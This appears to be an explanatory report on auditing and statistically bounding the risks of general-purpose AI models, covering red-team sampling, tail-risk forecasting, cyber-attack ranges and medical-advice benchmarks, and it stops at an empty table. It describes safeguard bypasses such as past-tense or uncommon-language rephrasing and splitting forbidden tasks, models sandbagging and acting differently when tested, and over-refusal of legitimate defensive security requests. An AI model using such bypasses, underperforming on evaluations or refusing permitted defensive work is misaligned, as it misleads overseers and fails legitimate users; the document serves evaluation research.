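# Auditing and evaluating the risks of general-purpose AI models across open-ended use

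## Why a general-purpose model is harder to assess than a narrow system

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of data, that can do many different tasks, including some its developer never planned for. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. The same model can summarise a contract, write software, explain a blood test and translate a poem. A narrow system does one defined job with known inputs and outputs, such as sorting e-mail, ranking search results or playing chess. Engineers have spent decades learning to test narrow systems, but their methods only partly apply to general-purpose models. Governments took up the problem jointly at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, which led to an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI.

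The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A technology's risk surface is the full set of ways it can cause harm, through accidents or malicious use, and it tends to grow with the number of uses. One malicious use is cyberattack assistance, in which a model makes it easier for someone to break into or damage computer systems. A model can also cause harm without anyone intending it, by giving harmful advice, for example on health, money or self-harm, that leads the person who follows it to injury or loss.

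The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to a particular use, such as a clinic that uses it to answer patients' questions or a bank that uses it to answer customers. Other writers define these roles differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also count anyone who adapts a model as a developer. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, distinguish upstream providers, who develop a model, from downstream providers, who market a product that contains one. They also distinguish the model from the system around it. They give ChatGPT as an example of a system, because it combines a model with a content filter. Testing the model alone can therefore give different results from testing the finished product.

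An evaluation is a test or study that measures what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Capability is what the model can do when testers prompt and equip it well. Propensity is how often it behaves in a given way under given conditions. A model might be able to write a program that exploits a security flaw but refuse 99 out of 100 requests to do so. Red-teaming is a search, by people or programs, for ways a model can fail or be misused. An audit is an independent check of a model, or of its developer's practices and claims, against a stated standard.

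### Measuring a spam filter

Bengio writes that evaluators can measure the main risks of a narrow AI system, such as a spam filter's likelihood of false positives, with relatively high confidence. He considers the risk that a general-purpose model will produce toxic language much harder to assess, partly because people disagree about what is toxic and partly because the answer depends on context, including the prompt and the user's intention.

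A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter marks as spam. The false positive rate, as *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) defines it, is the proportion of legitimate messages that suffer this fate. Suppose a company draws 10,000 legitimate messages at random from its recent mail, runs them through the filter and finds that it has wrongly blocked 50. The estimated rate is

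p = 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%.

The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.005 × 0.995 / 10,000) ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 0.14 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.36% and 0.64%. If 2,000 legitimate messages arrive each day, the company should expect to lose between 7 and 13 of them, and it can decide whether that is acceptable. Quadrupling the sample would halve the margin.

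Even for a spam filter, people disagree about how serious an error is. Researchers who compare filters have weighted a false positive as equal to a missed spam message, as 9 times worse, or as 999 times worse. An earlier paper, *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that the harm from an error varies between users, and that the organisers of a 2003 data-mining competition capped false positives at 1% without justifying the figure. But a lawyer who might lose a client over one missing message and a teenager who would never notice can still agree that the filter blocked 50 messages out of 10,000.

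### What changes with a chatbot

The calculation works because the sample comes from the same stream of mail that the filter will process, the recipient can usually tell a wanted message from spam, and whether a message was wrongly blocked does not depend on the recipient's character or plans. None of these conditions holds for a chatbot built on a general-purpose model.

Before release, a general-purpose model has no stream of real use to sample. A developer can sample conversations that people had with an older model, but a more capable model will attract new uses, and deployers will put it into settings that the developer has not seen. Bengio lists this uncertainty about use among the main obstacles to risk assessment, along with the vast range of outputs that an open-ended conversation can produce. Some users also look for the wording, or the language, that will get them a forbidden answer.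 Bengio and colleagues note that a prompt in a language uncommon in the training data can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards. Spammers adapt too, but the owner of a spam filter can draw a fresh sample next month and repeat the calculation with little effort.

There is also no agreed way to label an error. Competent graders will sometimes disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a question about chest pain is wrong, incomplete, or correct but likely to mislead a frightened reader. Bengio describes such human labels as fickle, with real disagreements that stem from culture, values and expertise. An average of the graders' verdicts therefore depends partly on who did the grading.

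The most serious difficulty is that the harm from answering a request can depend on who is asking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. A defender may ask how a particular persistence mechanism works, and an attacker would use the same words. A persistence mechanism is a technique that lets an intruder keep access to a machine. The models in the study systematically refused legitimate defensive requests that contained security-sensitive terms. Because the prompts come from a defence competition, they are good evidence of how refusals hinder defenders, but they cannot show how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped.

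Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to explain an attack technique, and it answers them all. If one asker in 100 is an attacker, the model has helped 100 attackers, but if only one in 10,000 is, it has helped one. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so an evaluator can't determine which case is real by reading them. A model that refused everyone would have turned away 9,900 honest people in the first case and 9,999 in the second.

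*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that asking users what they intend is of limited use because attackers can lie, and proposes basing refusals on the technical content of a request instead of its stated purpose. This would probably help evaluators, because two graders can agree more easily on what a piece of code does than on why somebody wants it. It would not make the harm measurable, because the same content still goes to both attackers and defenders.

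Whether advice is harmful also depends on the reader, but on their circumstances rather than their motives. The usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol is sound information for most adults, but it is dangerous for someone with severe liver disease or someone unknowingly taking the same drug in a cold remedy. The answer is the same in each case, and the model may have no way to tell which reader it has. A grader can therefore correctly mark the answer as accurate without knowing how risky it is.

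Deployers can make a general-purpose model somewhat easier to assess by narrowing its use. A bank that confines its assistant to questions about account fees can test it on a sample of its own customers' questions, and its staff know the fees well enough to check the answers. Bengio accepts that limiting a system to a specific use case can reduce the risk of unforeseen failures and misuse. But the bank's results are of little use to a clinic that uses the same model, and they hold only as long as customers cannot get the assistant to discuss other subjects.

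The risks of other complicated and dangerous technologies can be quantified. Bengio gives the example of nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Comparable methods for general-purpose AI are at a very early stage, and he doubts that some of the harms, such as bias and misinformation, can be quantified at all. Safety engineers rely instead on experienced specialists and checklists. Gipiškis and colleagues compiled a long catalogue of risk sources for this purpose, and they warn that neither the catalogue nor anything derived from it is exhaustive. They consider it even harder to decide what risk is acceptable, because that mixes moral with technical judgment. An engineer may be able to look up a threshold for a mature product in an approved standard, but no such standard exists for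 the most advanced AI.

### When the model can act

Everything above assumes that the model produces text and a person reads it. Developers and deployers increasingly build AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Agents can use tools, create files, take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents. This adds risks because an agent can cause harm without a person first reading its output and acting on it. Someone who gets bad advice about selling shares may distrust it, ask a friend or forget about it, but an agent with access to the brokerage account could sell the shares before anyone questions the decision. Bengio and colleagues say agents pose heightened risks because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does damage.

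Evaluators also have to test an agent's sequences of actions rather than single answers, because each action alters the files, accounts or machines that the next action meets. An agent that chose among only three actions at each of 20 steps could follow about 3.5 billion different sequences. That figure overstates the difficulty, since most of the sequences would be harmless or nearly the same as one another. But evaluators cannot avoid the problem by grading each step separately, because steps that look harmless individually can be part of an attack. Listing the machines on a network, checking which versions of software they run, and looking up the known flaws in those versions are each routine administration, but together they may be reconnaissance for a break-in.

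Attackers can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* lists this among the problems highlighted by real incidents, along with disguised intent and the use of models over long tasks. Its example is an attack that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documented in 2025 under the label GTG-1002. Agents also create a problem for defenders. A chatbot that is unsure about a request can ask what it is for, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* notes that an agent in the middle of a task may have nobody to ask. A mistaken refusal at that point could leave a repair half finished.

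Tools also affect what a model can do. Red-teaming results can change significantly depending on which tools the model has, according to Bengio and colleagues. A deployer who connects a model to a new tool after testing is therefore, in effect, using an untested system.

### Three limits of current tests

Bengio and colleagues identify three main limits on current evaluations. One is that many benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure. This is a common problem with multiple-choice tests, where a model can reach the right option by a shortcut and its score then overstates what it can do. Scores can also understate ability. Experimenters have observed models performing worse in evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. For some dangerous abilities, a faithful test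 would require the model to carry out part of the dangerous activity, which testers have good reasons to avoid. Asking a model questions about hacking, for example, does not directly test whether it can hack. The spam filter did not have this problem because testers could give it a sample of mail to sort, which is the job it was built to do.

Benchmark scores also do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, endorsing users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. A second study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found clinically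 unsafe or ambiguous responses from models that had done well on benchmarks. Both results concern models' responses rather than any injuries that followed, so neither fully measures risk. They do suggest that if a deployer chooses a model for patients by its benchmark score and then adjusts its tone, the score may no longer apply. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently in tests than in real use.

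Testing before release also cannot anticipate every way a model will fail. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers got past models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Evaluators can add past-tense requests to later tests, but this covers only a failure that somebody has already found. A clean result from a red team does not imply that the remaining risk is low, and the team's access and resources affect how much it finds. Bengio called such tests spot checks that are necessary and useful but cannot provide quantitative guarantees. How much a given number of clean spot checks can rule out depends on how the testers chose them and how many requests the model will receive after release.

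## What a limited number of tests can show about an unlimited range of uses

Suppose a developer puts 3,000 requests to a model and finds no harmful answers. The true failure rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that the requests happened to miss every failure. If the requests were drawn independently and at random from the model's actual use, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000.

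### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a request produces a failure, and let m be the number of requests in the test. If the requests are independent draws from the same mix, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

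p ≈ 3/m.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than one time in 20. The tested model's actual rate could be lower than 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 failures in a million conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

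Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has not yet caused a particular complication. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), cited in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), urged doctors to report an upper bound on the risk in such cases, since seeing no complications does not prove that the risk is zero.

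Kaur argues that clean test results have some value. If a model passes 299 independent tests, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and the public AdvBench set contains 520 harmful requests. Testers learn less about rare harms. Suppose they want to know whether a failure rate is p or half of p, perhaps because the developer claims to have halved it. Kaur calculates that if p is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds in favour of the higher figure. Kaur recommends that, for harms that rare, the field stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

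The calculation also assumes that each test adds new information. A set of 3,000 requests might consist of 100 requests, each reworded 30 times. If all the rewordings of a request passed or failed together, the set would amount to only 100 tests, and the bound would be 3%. Rewordings do not always pass or fail together, so the right figure probably lies between 3% and the bound for 3,000 independent tests.

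### Uses that nobody tested

The bound of 3/m holds only for the mix of requests that the testers drew from. The public is exposed to the deployment distribution, which is the actual mix of requests and situations that a model meets after release. Divide that mix into types of use, such as homework help, programming and medical questions. If each type makes up a share w of all requests and fails at a rate p, the overall failure rate is

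P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Now suppose that the developer's 3,000 clean tests covered 98% of use, in the right proportions, and that nobody tested the other 2%. The tests bound the failure rate on the covered part at 0.1%. They provide no information about the rest, where the rate could in principle be 100%. The bound on the overall rate is therefore

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%.

In a million conversations, that allows about 21,000 failures instead of 1,000. Even 3 million tests of the covered uses, with no failures, would lower the bound on the overall failure rate only to 2.0%. If the developer instead ran 60 tests on the neglected 2% and found no failures, that would bound its failure rate at 5% and the overall rate at about 0.2%. (Two separate 95% bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.) A developer with a limited budget should therefore usually test neglected uses before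 adding more tests of familiar ones.

A model is unlikely to fail on every request in an untested area. If the developer assumes that the failure rate there is at most 1%, which is ten times the bound for the tested uses, the overall bound falls to about 0.12%. The 1% assumption may be reasonable, but the 3,000 tests do not support it, and it could be badly wrong for requests in uncommon languages, for example.

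If the testers had drawn 3,000 requests at random from real use, about 60 would have come from the untested 2%, so chance is not a plausible reason for that much use to be missed. Whole areas go untested because the requests came from somewhere else, such as an older model's users or the testers' imaginations. Random sampling can still miss much rarer uses. A type that makes up one request in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 draws, but it would account for about 100 conversations in every million. Before release, the developer also has no way to be sure that the untested share is 2% and not 10%.

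An acceptable average can hide a high failure rate in one type of use. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) covers a narrow system, object detection by laser sensors, and requires a minimum number of failure-free tests for each condition. Under the same rule, 3,000 failure-free tests spread over 50 types of use would leave 60 per type, enough to bound each type's failure rate at only 5%. For all 50 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each would have to rise to about 11%, because any of the 50 could be wrong. Getting every type down to 0.1% would take at least 150,000 failure-free tests. Engineers can list the conditions for a sensor, but nobody has a complete list of uses for a chatbot.

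### One request, many answers

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can pass one time, with a refusal, and fail the next, with a harmful answer. The elicitation probability is the chance that sending a particular request once produces the behaviour being tested for. A tester can estimate it by sending the request many times and calculating the share of answers that show the behaviour.

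*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures how often a safety verdict based on one answer differs from the majority verdict from 20 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the two verdicts disagreed for about 7.5% of prompts. Using three answers per prompt reduced the disagreement to 5%. The majority verdict is a lenient standard, since a prompt counts as safe even if 9 of its 20 answers are harmful.

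Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for much rarer failures. They gave five small models 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without trying to trick the models. One request asked for help writing a deceptive e-mail to get people's banking details. For each request, they collected one answer in which the model always chose the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. An automatic grader marked the answers.

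| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On one try, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to five of the 313 requests, but it eventually did so for about three-quarters of them. It tied with Qwen2.5-7B on one try, but after 10,000 tries its share of requests with a harmful answer was ten percentage points higher. These are small models, and the largest commercial ones may refuse more consistently. But anyone who can resend a request can exploit even a small chance of a harmful answer. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, someone who sends the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

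### Forecasting from near misses

Elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely each request is to produce a failure, give testers more information than a count of zero failures. If a model refuses all 1,000 test requests, it will still have come closer to failing on some than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast how likely the worst requests are to produce a failure when a model receives many more of them. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

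The method starts by converting each request's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. The testers rank the requests and take the ten highest scores. For each of these they estimate S(ψ), the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a nearly straight line at the top of the range:

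ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer requests exceed a higher score. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten points by least squares and then extend it beyond the highest score in the test.

Let Q(n) be the score that one request in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −ln n, so

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The paper's formula has ln n − b where this one has ln n + b. The minus sign does not follow from the paper's previous line and appears to be a slip. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with the plus sign. The last step turns the score Q back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

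Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the most dangerous one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth most dangerous has 1 in 10,000. Their scores are −1.93 and −2.22. A line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.5, so Q is about −1.36 and the elicitation probability is about 2%. The developer should therefore expect the most dangerous of 100,000 requests to produce a harmful answer about one time in 50, although no request in the test did so more than one time in 1,000. With the minus sign, the formula would give the most dangerous of the original 1,000 requests an elicitation probability of 97% instead of 0.1%.

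Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n requests, which is the 2% in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. In the example the line reaches 50% at about one request in 100 billion, which is much too far beyond a test of 1,000 requests for anyone to rely on. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n requests gets one answer:

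1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if each request carries little risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests written by a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, with 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared it with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false reassurance.

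The method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses were typically off by a factor of more than 1,000. The method did better on behaviour frequency, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, the errors were 1.3 for the method and 2.5 for the baseline.

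Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computing power to calculate, but real answers can convey the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

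Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast the effect of system prompts, which are the instructions a deployer gives a model for a particular job. They generated 100,000 of these and forecast how likely the worst would be to make the model choose a misaligned multiple-choice answer, such as one that increased its own power. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. This is encouraging for developers who cannot inspect every deployer's set-up, but they acknowledge that the model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended use. None of their experiments extended a forecast by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would take six.

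### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are small. If a request gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, in which they sample from a model that fails more often and then correct for the difference.

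Researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less. They send it the request many times, and a grader marks each answer as harmful or harmless. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the probability that the original model gives a harmful answer. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

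The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, though with only 20 questions for each. Sycophancy can lead to harmful advice if, for example, a model agrees with someone's plan to stop taking a medicine. But the method requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so an outsider who can only send requests to a commercial model can't use it. The experiments also cover only single questions to models that answer without extended reasoning, so they do not show how well the method would work for agents.

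In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object that such estimates come without a guarantee. They start from the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that gives both a lower and an upper bound. At 95% confidence, it splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two, so after m clean samples the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/m), or about 3.7/m instead of 3/m.

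Their own method can replace that zero with a proven minimum. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible answers to a prompt form a tree with a probability on each branch. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When it reaches a partial answer that is already harmful, it adds the probability of getting there to a running total and moves on. The total counts only the harmful branches the program has found, so it can never exceed the true elicitation probability, though a poor search may leave it far below.

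In one experiment, on cyberattack assistance, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B which Python packages (ready-made software) would help someone hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens in total. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and, at one of the more random settings, gave an upper bound of 9.2% on the probability of one. At the same setting, the tree search proved a lower bound of about 4 in 100 million. The true probability could therefore lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude.

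A positive lower bound proves that the model can give a harmful answer to that prompt, and the search gives the developer examples to train against. But showing that harmful answers are rare requires an upper bound, which still comes from ordinary sampling. Both bounds apply only to a single prompt.

### When real requests differ from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. They suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release. Some developers now replay past conversations with a new model, a method called deployment simulation. Jones and colleagues did not study how much new uses would make the forecasts less accurate.

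The forecasts can fail even when the test has the same mix of prompts as real use. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts would contain about 100. If the dangerous prompts differ in kind from the rest, the highest scores in the test come only from ordinary prompts, and the forecast based on them is too low.

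Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts on real data were too low for all eleven models they tested. They took prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They split the prompts at random into a test set and a deployment set, yet in one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

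This is a much worse result than Jones and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that a single model, following a single set of instructions, wrote all of their requests about a given substance, whereas many different people wrote WildChat's prompts. If so, the WildChat result is probably the better guide to public use, although an offensive first word is only a crude sign of harm.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. But the training set would probably have to include the rare kinds of request, and a developer who already had those could test them directly.

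### Attackers who adapt

The formulas treat requests as independent draws, but an attacker can read a refusal and try something else. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Even without deliberate trickery, rewording could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording, which reduces the average number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer from about a million to about five.

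When Llama-3.1-8B was given each request in a subset of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of them in their original wording. With the worst rewording of each request, it did so for 61%. Angell and colleagues also report that estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request must have had versions in both groups. This makes prediction easier than it would be for new topics, or for wordings that an attacker has spent a week improving.

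The average failure rate over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to a model's safety against a determined attacker. The rate may also change. Once somebody publishes a wording that makes the model fail, others can copy it, and a type of request that was very rare before release can quickly become more frequent.

Kaur's calculations suggest that testers should adapt too. The value of a clean result depends on how much more often the testing procedure succeeds against an unsafe model than against an acceptably safe one. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test that must distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence of safety. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, not measured.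 To apply Kaur's result, a red team would have to try its methods on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and there may be few such models for the most serious harms.

### Graders that make mistakes

When there are thousands of answers to grade, testers usually use a program. If the program misses half of the harmful answers, it will detect failures at half the true rate, so 3,000 tests with no detected failures will give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. More generally, m such tests give a bound of 3/(m × s), where s is the share of harmful answers that the program catches. For a kind of harm that the program cannot detect, s is zero and no number of tests gives any bound.

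False alarms matter most in searches for rare harm. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, which would be excellent for most purposes, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 74%, could therefore be due to grading mistakes. They acknowledge that automatic graders are fallible. The agreement between importance sampling and ordinary sampling doesn't rule out such mistakes, because the same grader marked the answers for both.

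In the Wi-Fi experiment, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three software names. One was Scapy, a package for sending and inspecting network traffic that administrators also use for legitimate work. Some answers that named Scapy also warned that hacking is illegal, and these still counted as harmful. The mathematical proof is still correct, but its lower bound is on how often one of the names appears, not on how often the model gives an attacker useful help.

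Harmful advice is harder to grade, because it may contain no telltale word. An answer about paracetamol can be dangerous because it leaves out a question about liver disease, and a program that searches for forbidden terms would pass it. A second language model might detect the omission, but the measured failure rate would then depend on that model's medical knowledge. Developers could ask doctors to mark a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. But if only one in 10,000 of those answers is harmful, the doctors would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

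## Fixed tests of hacking skill and of advice

The calculations so far treat a test as a sample of requests, but most published results come from fixed tests, which give every model the same tasks under the same conditions and score the results by the same rule. The designers choose the tasks, the tools and instructions the model gets, how long it can work, how many attempts it has and what counts as success. Changing any of these can change the score, so designers keep them constant to compare newer models with older ones.

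Hacking is one of the easier skills to mark. In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system with a security weakness. A model that reports the right string has almost certainly broken in, and a program can check the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and now has 96 self-contained tasks. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually call for at least ten years' experience.

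No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each of these tasks tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines.

### A simulated break-in

AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it involves finding out what is on the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing passwords and other credentials, moving from one machine to the next,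 and working out how programs function without seeing their source code.

The model repeatedly reasons about what to do, issues a command and reads the result. It has the tools in Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that professional security testers use, and it can process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. When the record of its work gets too long, the software condenses it. Testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones, so a model gets credit for progress even if it never reaches the database.

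In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

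With only ten attempts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is roughly 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so these results alone do not establish that the newer version is better. There is other evidence that it is, since it was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower concerns operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

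AISI's July results cover two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

At these prices, an attacker can afford several attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But on a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it could not be sure about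 well-defended ones.

The results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. Models were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects they would improve further with more tokens. AISI limits its self-contained tasks to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. When a model gets everything right, testers know only that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure.

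### Physicians' criteria for advice

Advice can't be graded by checking for a hidden flag, as hacking exercises can. OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to grade models' health advice. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either an ordinary user or a health professional. For each conversation, physicians (262 in total) wrote criteria for judging the model's next reply. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. A second model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

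Suppose someone describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm, and the criteria give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the possible causes and 5 for asking about medicines. A reply that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 50%, and so does a reply that explains the causes and asks about medicines but never mentions an ambulance, even though the person could die as a result. An average score over thousands of conversations therefore measures quality much better than it measures danger.

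No reply can satisfy every physician when they disagree about what it should contain. One version of the test, HealthBench Consensus, keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed were important. HealthBench Hard contains the conversations that models handled worst, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied its newest flagship model, gives these scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the replies:

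| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
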